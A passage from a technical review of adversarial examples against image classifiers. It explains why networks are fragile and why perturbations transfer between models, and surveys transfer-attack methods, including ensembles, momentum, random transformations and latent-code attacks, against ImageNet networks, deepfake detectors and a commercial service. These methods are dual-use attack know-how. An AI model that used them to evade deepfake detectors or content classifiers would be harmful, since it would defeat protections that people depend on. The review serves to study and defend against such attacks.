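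The number of network inputs doesn't seem to be the only cause. One of the architectures, built on CLIP, resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network has the same number of inputs at every resolution. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed to fool it on the seed images still fell about tenfold as resolution increased. Finer detail in the images or more freedom for the attacker must account for that drop.

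They also measured the extra cost of forcing a particular wrong label. In theory, if the classes are spread evenly enough, an attacker who wants to reach a region that fills a share $V$ of the input space has to travel at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}}$$

farther than one who accepts any wrong label. This is 0.86 for a tenth of the space, whatever the number of dimensions. Real classes violate the theorem's assumptions, but the measured cost was also modest. Averaged over target classes, a chosen label required a change 1.9 to 2.0 times as long at 64 pixels, and 1.5 to 2.0 times as long at 400. The ratio fell for seeds and food, but for image generators it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

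Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks makes vulnerability grow with resolution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration of measure alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### More features than dimensions

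The superposition account concerns the network's internal activations. It assumes that each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in a layer, and that the layer's activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present, $a_i$. The network reads feature $j$ by measuring the activation along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

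The sum is interference from other features. It would vanish if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so interference usually stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, and their effects add up just as small pixel changes do in the linear argument. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 1.

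Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features occur rarely, so varying their frequency changes the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks aimed at single features. Vulnerability to gradient attacks followed the same trend, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as a robust one.

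Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for a real network, ResNet18 on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, unaltered images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 for images altered by the single-step attack and 351 for those attacked with projected gradient descent. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might need more features to describe any unusual activation.

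*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the source of the weight-decay result in the previous section, used a task in which the correct label can be calculated after any change to the input. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the inputs into $m$ dimensions and then computes scores for $k$ classes. When $m$ equalled $k$, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as $k/m$ grew.

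They also derived the best attack from the network's weights and compared it with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula for the best attack is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack on a linear network should find that direction whether or not there is superposition.

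A similar problem affects their results for vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. But with two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so changing two scores largely fixes the rest. The correlation also describes the pattern of an attack and doesn't measure how small a successful attack can be.

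### Which results separate the accounts?

Adversarially trained networks contradict the simplest form of the geometric account. Crawford's ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.9% of unaltered images and had 0.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Crawford's adversarially trained network misclassified 12.2% of unaltered images but had 61.6% accuracy under attack. It was much harder to attack despite making about twice as many ordinary errors, so the error rate doesn't determine how close the errors are to ordinary inputs. Concentration of measure can still limit how robust an imperfect classifier can be, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks do so much worse under attack than adversarially trained ones.

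The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish the feature account from the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation combines many useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network could learn from it. Superposition could also produce Nakkiran's bugs if networks trained from different seeds arranged their features differently.

The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility comes from the data, because a small change can reverse a faint pattern however the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. One test is to change the data and keep the training method fixed. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features an adversarially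 trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. In Crawford's replication, this raised accuracy under attacks of size 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%, but accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 was only 2.0%.

Changing the data therefore helps, but only against small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network still learned non-robust features from the rebuilt images. They conclude that the data don't fully determine which features a network learns.

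The opposite test keeps the data fixed and gives the network more room. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the extra room eliminated adversarial examples, but that task contains none of the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe. Repeating the test on photographs would require a way to reduce superposition without changing anything else about the network, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they don't have.

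## Why do different inputs and different models share adversarial directions?

Different inputs share adversarial directions because the decision boundaries near them face in similar directions. Different models share them mainly when they have learned similar features from similar data. Neither kind of sharing is complete, since a perturbation that works on most images has to be much larger than one made for a single image, and two equally fragile models can fail along different directions.

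### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single vector $v$ with

$$\|v\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[\hat k(x+v) \ne \hat k(x)\big] \ge q,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$ and $q$ is the share of images whose label should change. They started with $v = 0$ and went through 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten per class. Whenever $v$ failed to change a photograph's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would take the shifted photograph across the decision boundary, added it to $v$, and moved $v$ back within the budget if it had become too large.

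The finished perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Their L-infinity budget was 10/255, two and a half times the usual one for ImageNet. Even a perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so they slightly overstate the number of new errors.

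In a linear classifier, a single vector can change the label of almost every image. If the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, adding $v$ to any image changes that logit by $w_k \cdot v$. The logit of the class with the largest $w_k \cdot v$ therefore rises relative to all the others, and if $v$ is long enough, every image receives that class's label. This label is correct for images that belong to the class, so $v$ fools the classifier on only one class when there are two, but on almost every image when there are 1,000.

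GoogLeNet behaved similarly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label most images of each class received after the perturbation, and found that a few "dominant" labels accounted for most of the results. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. A linear classifier would have only one dominant label for each long perturbation, so the network's response must still have depended on the image, because it had several.

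A network also has more than one universal perturbation. The researchers obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training photographs, each at least 84 degrees from the others. They also retrained VGG-F on photographs altered with ten universal perturbations, but a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round of retraining gave no further improvement.

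### The directions boundaries face

To find out why so many images respond to the same vector, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the decision boundary near different images. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, $r(x)$, meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. They scaled these perturbations to length one and made them the columns of a matrix:

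$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ show how its columns spread over perpendicular directions. If the boundary had the same orientation near every image, as it does for a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value would be above zero. If the orientation were random near each image, the singular values would decline slowly. For the CaffeNet network they declined quickly, so the columns lay mostly in a small subspace.

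The researchers then tested this subspace on images that had played no part in the analysis. They took the 100 most important directions and drew a random vector from their span, with an L2 length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, about 4% of the length of a typical image. The vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of the new images. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space changed 10%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%. The 38% is high because, if each image had one flat boundary nearby, random vectors could change at most half of the labels on average, since a vector and its reverse could not both cross the boundary.

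The decision boundaries near different images have similar but far from identical orientations, so a perturbation that works on most images must be longer than one made for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. Fawzi and colleagues' law for random directions then puts the nearest boundary only about 50 units away. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore a tenth as long as the noise, but about 40 times as long as the best perturbation for one image.

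This result agrees with the studies by Fawzi, Jetley and their colleagues, who found shared directions by measuring how the boundary curves. Researchers have also found universal perturbations without locating any boundary. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method that uses the Jacobian of a network's internal layer, which is the matrix of rates at which the layer's activations change with each pixel value. The Jacobian's leading singular vectors are the image changes that disturb the layer most, and they changed a large share of labels even when computed from a small number of images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* treats a universal perturbation as the one-dimensional case of an attack confined to a fixed subspace, and proves lower bounds on how often such attacks succeed.

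### Building each perturbation from shared directions

If boundaries near different images face similar ways, a short list of directions might be enough to build a good perturbation for any image. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, model the perturbation for image $x$ as

$$\delta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j(x)\, d_j.$$

The directions $d_1, \ldots, d_M$ are the same for all images, and only the weights $c_j(x)$ change. A universal perturbation is the special case in which the weights are also the same for all images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, weighted sums of these directions produced effective attacks on individual images that also transferred well to other networks.

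Such a model is informative only if $M$ is small. If there are as many independent directions as pixel values, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any perturbation, so a good fit would not be evidence of sharing.

Liu and Canu (2025), two members of the same group, extended the idea in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*. They learned the directions one after another and found that those learned from one network also worked on others. They concluded that the distribution of the data causes adversarial examples. Shared directions are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because networks trained on the same images usually also have similar designs and training methods.

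### How far apart are two models' boundaries?

Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, consider it natural to expect that most networks are sensitive to some of the same directions, whatever the input. Universal perturbations offer some support. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's perturbation on the other five. VGG-19's perturbation changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the other networks' labels, with the highest rate on VGG-16, the network most similar to it. GoogLeNet's changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. Random noise of the same size would probably change more than 10% of labels too, since these perturbations could be almost twice as long as the vectors in the noise experiment. However, *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) reports that universal perturbations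 often fail to transfer between architectures.

Fooling rates don't show how closely two models' boundaries agree, so Tramèr and colleagues measured this directly. They moved an input $x$ along a direction $d$ of length one and recorded how far it travelled before model $f$ changed its label. They called this the minimum distance:

$$\text{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x+\epsilon d) \ne f(x)\}.$$

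The inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' boundaries along the same direction:

$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \big|\,\text{MinDist}_d(f_1,x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2,x)\,\big|.$$

If the first model's boundary is 2 units from an input in some direction and the second's is 2.5 units away in the same direction, the inter-boundary distance is 0.5. A perturbation of length 3 in that direction crosses both boundaries, while one of length 2.2 crosses only the first.

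They measured these distances towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the model assigned to another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained either on MNIST digits or to detect Android malware. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input in all three directions. On MNIST, for instance, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the input in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary.

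Models agree in that direction partly because they are accurate. Two accurate models must both change their label somewhere between a 3 and a 7, which limits how far apart their boundaries can be. The adversarial direction is a better test, because accuracy doesn't require the second model to change its label there. The support vector machine was an exception in the adversarial direction. When Tramèr and colleagues used it to choose that direction, the other models' boundaries were much farther from its own. They attribute this to the way it combines separate classifiers for each digit.

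For a pair of neural networks on MNIST, the average distance from an input to the source network's decision boundary, measured in the adversarial direction, was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart. When the target network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries rose to 0.63. An attacker would then need a perturbation of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, still less than half of the 5 units the attack used. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the defence had barely moved the boundary and had mainly made the gradient less useful to an attacker.

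These averages also explain why a perturbation's length matters so much for transfer. An attacker who stops just past the first model's boundary, at 1.7 units, will often not reach the second model's boundary.

### A perturbation made without any model

Some adversarial directions come directly from the data. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, Tramèr and colleagues took half the difference between the average image of each class and moved every image towards the other class:

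$$\delta = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\big), \qquad r = -\epsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Computing $r$ requires the training images and their labels, but no model. Consider a linear classifier with score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. If the two classes are equally common, the average margin after the shift is

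$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x+r)\big] = \|w\|\,\Delta\,\big(\|\delta\| - \epsilon\big).$$

The margin is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Its average reaches zero at $\epsilon = \|\delta\|$ for every linear classifier with a positive $\Delta$, however it was trained. These classifiers therefore all share this adversarial direction, and the perturbation is small when the class averages are close.

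For other models, Tramèr and colleagues treated the last layer as a linear classifier of the features from the earlier layers. The argument then requires that the last layer's weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages of the features, and that a shift between class averages in pixel space produce a similar shift in feature space.

They tested the argument on MNIST images of 3s and 7s, using shifts of L2 length 4. A person could still read the shifted digits, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

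| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | $\Delta$ in the last layer | Does the shift carry over to the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the shift reduced the first three models to about that level or below. The convolutional network had the best-aligned last layer but was the hardest to fool, because its earlier layers did not turn the pixel shift into the corresponding shift in features. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

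Tramèr and colleagues also found that every linear or quadratic model without a positive $\Delta$ had low accuracy. Accurate models of these two kinds therefore share a weakness on this task. An L-infinity version of the attack, with a budget of 0.3, reduced accuracy on all ten digits to between 2% for a linear model and 66% for a convolutional one. On the malware task, changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features lowered accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

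### Fragile models that fail in different directions

Two accurate but fragile models do not always share adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues built a task that shows this. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of L2 length 4 transferred between them.

They then added a pattern to two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is an XOR pattern, named after the logical operation that tests whether two inputs differ.

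The product of the two pixels, $x_1 x_2$, is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so it predicts the label perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product because its score includes products of pixel values, but a linear model cannot. If both pixels have magnitude $a$, they add $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ to the linear model's score, which is $a(w_1+w_2)$ for one version of the 7 and $-a(w_1+w_2)$ for the other. The two versions of the 3 also give opposite values, so no choice of weights consistently favours one digit. The linear model therefore does not use the pattern and still relies on the strokes.

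Both models remained fragile, but to different attacks. The usual gradient attack on the strokes fooled only the linear model, and a change to the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. This second attack has to flip the sign of just one pixel, because flipping both, as Tramèr and colleagues describe, would leave their product unchanged. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models at once.

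The two models were trained on the same images and both were highly accurate. Each had weaknesses, but they had learned different features. Adversarial examples therefore transfer only if both models learn the same weakness from the data, and fragility alone isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how often real datasets resemble this one.

Networks trained on real photographs share only some of the adversarial directions around an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, searched for perturbations that raised one ImageNet network's loss while keeping another's low. An ordinary attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 99.87% of images and also fooled a VGG-16 on 50.28%. With the new objective, the attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.63% of images but the VGG-16 on only 0.58%. These perturbations resemble the "bugs"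 that Nakkiran made, except that the network they were designed not to fool had a different architecture from the one they attacked.

### Backbone, pretraining and data

The XOR task shows that sharing depends on what models learn, but not which parts of training matter most in practice. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied these parts separately. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of three choices:

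- six backbones, the network architectures on which the detectors were built, of which three were convolutional networks and three transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- five training sets, of which four each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8/255 to make it classify them as authentic, then tested the perturbed images on the other 59 detectors. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, based on Carlini and Wagner's attack, optimised each perturbation to keep working under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detectors they were made for, but on other detectors AutoAttack succeeded only 7.2% of the time on average and the second attack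 only 19.5%.

For each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared the factor and pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the increase in attack success, in percentage points.

| Shared by both detectors | AutoAttack | Attack that survives small transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
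| Type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for the other attack. How much two detectors share therefore depends on the attack as well as the detectors.

The difference fits Crawford's finding that perturbations usually still work after flips, crops and rotations if they alter shared features, but rarely do if they exploit one network's flaws. An attack designed to work despite small transformations should therefore tend to alter shared features, which come from the data. This is an interpretation, because Mamede and colleagues did not measure the detectors' gradients or internal features.

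Shared pretraining could matter simply because two detectors with the same backbone start from the same weights. That can't explain the whole effect for the second attack. The average of 21.3 points covers 870 matched comparisons, and in 750 of them the two detectors had different backbones and so different starting weights. Even if shared pretraining had raised success by the maximum of 100 points in each of the other 120, the average increase in these 750 would still be nearly 9 points. For AutoAttack, the same calculation doesn't rule out that shared starting weights explain the whole effect.

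Models can also share many adversarial directions even when average transfer is low. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether the target detector was fooled by at least one perturbation from a surrogate detector that had a different backbone and had not seen the target's complete training set. On average, at least one succeeded for 64.5% of images. This is a best case for the attacker, who would have 60 or 80 perturbations to try per image and would need to know which one worked. But it shows that different surrogates share directions with the target around different images.

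The study has one training run for each combination, so it can't separate these effects from chance differences between runs. The task may also make transfer easier than it is for ordinary photographs. With two classes, every successful attack on a manipulated face leads to the same wrong answer, whereas an ImageNet image has 999 possible wrong labels.

### Why ImageNet networks appear to share so little

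*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) is mainly about defended models, but it also reports almost no alignment between the gradients of four ordinary ImageNet networks. The researchers mapped whether each network's gradient would raise, lower or leave alone each pixel value, and the similarity between two networks' maps was close to zero. Adversarial images made for a ResNet-50 by projected gradient descent fooled the other three networks only 2.8% of the time at a budget of 4/255, and 6.2% at 16/255. These results seem to contradict those of Tramèr and colleagues, who found that different models' boundaries nearly coincided on MNIST.

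*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were almost perpendicular. Yet when adversarial images were made for one network, the others classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. The perturbations were large, typically changing each pixel value by about 23 steps. The study also mapped the networks' decision boundaries around one photograph, in a plane containing one network's gradient and a random direction. The five networks' boundaries had similar outlines. One network also had a small region near the photograph where it alone was wrong, so an adversarial image from that region would not transfer to the others.

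Nearly perpendicular gradients are compatible with transfer if the perturbation is long enough. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients. If the second network's boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$, an attacker who moves along the first network's gradient reaches it after a distance of

$$\ell = \frac{r}{c}.$$

The nearest boundary is an estimated 50 units away, or about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. If the cosine $c$ is 0.01, which would look like zero on most plots, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.2/0.01 = 20. A typical change of 23/255 per pixel value gives a length of 35, which is enough, but a budget of 4/255 allows at most 6.1. Random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.01 is more than chance would usually produce.

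*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) provides some evidence that this slight alignment matters. The researchers trained a VGG-16 so that its gradients pointed away from those of other models. Adversarial images from several other architectures fooled this network less often than they fooled an ordinary VGG-16. The training could have changed other properties of the network too, but the result would be surprising if the gradients of ordinary networks were not aligned.

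Perturbation length doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer. At 16/255 the largest possible length is 24, not far below the 35 of the 2016 images, but Wang and colleagues found only 6.2% transfer with plain projected gradient descent. Their target networks were newer, and two of the three were transformers, unlike any of the 2016 networks. The attack matters as well. In the same 2026 tests, a method designed for transfer, starting from the same ResNet-50, fooled the other networks 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% of the time at 4/255. Wang and colleagues caution that success at the larger budget may partly reflect general damage to the image. But the size of the change can't be the only reason, because projected gradient descent rarely succeeded with the same budget.

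On MNIST, the boundaries of two neural networks were about 20% of the minimum distance apart, so a perturbation only slightly longer than necessary would often transfer. On ImageNet, the 2016 perturbations were more than 100 times as long as the estimated distance to the nearest boundary. One likely reason for the difference is that there are few ways to classify digits accurately. A 3 and a 7 differ in a few strokes at predictable positions, and accurate simple models have to use the direction given by the average images of the two classes. Photographs of one object vary in position, size and background, so their average shows very little, and networks can reach similar accuracy with different combinations of features. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that similar weights, one proposed cause of transfer, may occur only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, since researchers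 found that the weights of ImageNet models were not alike.

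## How do attackers make one input fool several models?

Suppose an attacker wants a single image to fool two linear models. Each model has two classes and a flat decision boundary at a distance of 1 from the image, and the shortest route to that boundary runs along the model's weight vector. If the two weight vectors are 60 degrees apart, each unit of movement along the first brings the image only half a unit closer to the second boundary, so the image crosses the first boundary after 1 unit and the second after 2. The direction halfway between the vectors is 30 degrees from each, and an image moved that way crosses both boundaries after $1/\cos 30°$, or about 1.15 units.

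If the vectors are 90 degrees apart, the bisector needs 1.41 units, and moving along the first vector never crosses the second boundary.

An attacker who has only the first model can overshoot, moving the input well past that model's boundary in the hope of crossing the second model's boundary too. In the example, this works at 60 degrees with a budget of at least 2, but not at 90 degrees. An attacker who has several surrogate models, called an ensemble, can look for one direction that fools all of them.

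The target model is normally not in the ensemble, so the attacker needs a direction that also works on a model they have never seen. Suppose any two of the models, including the target, have weight vectors with the same cosine $c$. If the attacker moves along the average of $k$ surrogates' weight vectors, scaled to equal length, the image reaches the target's boundary after

$$\ell_k = \frac{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,c}}{c\,\sqrt{k}}.$$

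| Surrogates | Distance if $c$ = 0.5 (60 degrees apart) | Distance if $c$ = 0.01 (almost perpendicular) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 71 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 51 |
| 16 | 1.46 | 27 |
| No limit | 1.41 | 10 |

Averaging helps because the parts of the weight vectors that differ between models largely cancel, while the part they share remains. It helps most when the models have little in common, as with ImageNet networks, whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. But if the target shares nothing with the surrogates, $c$ is zero and no number of surrogates is enough.

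### Attacking several networks at once

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* introduced the ensemble attack in 2016. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a label $t$ that the attacker has chosen. For $k$ surrogates, the targeted version minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(t)\Big) + \lambda\, d,$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the chosen label, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and $d$ is the size of the change. The researchers used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. They attacked four of the networks together and tested the results on the fifth, repeating this with each network in turn as the unseen one.

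| | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: unseen network still correct | 5% to 39% | 0% to 6% |
| Untargeted: typical change per pixel value | about 23 steps | about 17 steps |
| Targeted: unseen network gives the chosen label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |
| Targeted: typical change per pixel value | about 23 steps | about 30 steps |

In the untargeted case, the ensemble did better than the single surrogate with smaller perturbations. Its targeted perturbations were larger, but size alone doesn't explain their success, because enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations brought no improvement.

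The study's boundary maps, described in the previous section, suggest why targeted attacks are harder. In the plane that follows one network's gradient, each network produced between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. An image moved far enough along the gradient therefore gets a wrong label, but rarely the one the attacker chose. In a second plane, which contained a targeted ensemble perturbation, the chosen label occupied a closed patch for each network. The surrogates' patches had almost the same centre, where the unseen network had a much smaller patch. Overshooting is less useful here because the image can leave the patch on the other side.

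One weakness of the ensemble loss is that it can stay low even when one surrogate isn't fooled. If three surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it almost none, the average is still 75% and the loss is only 0.29. This may be why the surrogates themselves gave the chosen label only 63% to 99% of the time. Later attacks average the networks' logits or losses instead. When the losses are averaged, a single surrogate that gives the chosen label almost no probability makes the combined loss very large.

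The researchers also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know. They judged that 76% of the images made with an ensemble received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For images made with a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Getting more from one surrogate

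Later researchers have often tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and compared them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. In most tests the surrogate was a ResNet-50. The table gives average success on seven other undefended networks, three convolutional and four transformers, calculated from the published results.

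| Attack | Average success on seven unseen networks |
|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 28.5% |
| Many steps | 19.6% |
| Many steps with momentum | 34.3% |
| Best attack that modifies the gradient calculation | 86.7% |
| Momentum with random resizing and padding | 50.9% |
| Best attack with random transformations | 96.5% |
| Best attack on internal features | 80.7% |

The plain many-step attack fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time, yet it transferred less often than a single step. Its later steps follow details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. Momentum reduces this effect by keeping a running total of past gradients,

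$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},$$

and moving the image along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The constant $\mu$ determines how quickly old gradients fade. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel.

Other attacks average the gradient over random points near the current image. The best of these looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, so a small difference between the surrogate's boundary and the target's matters less.

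Attacks with random transformations maximise the average loss over altered copies of the image,

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $T$ might resize, shift or rotate the image. A linear model shows why this resembles an ensemble. If the matrix $T$ describes the transformation, then $w \cdot (Tx) = (T^{\top}w)\cdot x$. Each transformed copy therefore acts like another model, with the weight vector $T^{\top}w$.

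For small shifts, averaging the gradients of all the shifted copies amounts to blurring the original image's gradient, which takes much less computation than finding a gradient for each copy. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined this blurring with random resizing and four surrogate models, and fooled eight then-current defended models 82% of the time on average.

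Feature attacks target activations in a middle layer rather than the final scores. The rationale is that middle layers of different networks have more in common than their final scores do. These attacks typically minimise $\sum_j \Delta_j\, \phi_j(x+\delta)$, where $\phi_j$ is an activation and $\Delta_j$ estimates how much it supports the correct class. One method estimates $\Delta_j$ by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random parts masked.

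Adding surrogates also helped in the benchmark. On the four transformers, the momentum attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with the ResNet-50 alone and 54.4% with an ensemble of four convolutional networks. The best attack with random transformations reached 94.8% with just the ResNet-50, so varying copies of an image can help more than adding a few networks. However, the attacks don't all use the same amount of computation, and many of the strongest compute gradients for many copies at every step.

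These rates include images that a network would have misclassified anyway, but this matters little for the strongest attacks. The vision transformer ViT, for example, misclassified only 7.5% of images under the plain many-step attack, so its ordinary error rate is probably no higher than that. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

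### Perturbing an image's latent code

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, changed a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. They used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its encoder converts an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and its decoder $D$ turns a code back into an image. The attack adjusts $z$ to minimise

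$$-\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[L\big(f(T(D(z))),\, y\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; |D(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first term raises the surrogate's loss under random resizing and cropping. The second penalises changes beyond $\varepsilon$, which Shaar and colleagues set to 16/255. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes across large parts of the picture. Shaar and colleagues argue that such changes survive resizing better than fine noise and affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share.

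The attack succeeded against four transformers 86.5% of the time with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with 72.8% for the best of seven other attacks. The comparison did not include the transformation attack that scored 94.8% on the same four kinds of transformer in the benchmark.

The penalty also doesn't keep perturbations within the intended limit of 16/255. Shaar and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. A perturbation within the limit has a ratio of at least 24.05 decibels, but theirs averaged 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps per value. Encoding and decoding a photograph with the autoencoder, without any attack, already changes it by about 13 steps, close to the limit of 16. Some of the advantage over attacks with a strict limit may therefore come from larger changes.

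### Searching fewer directions

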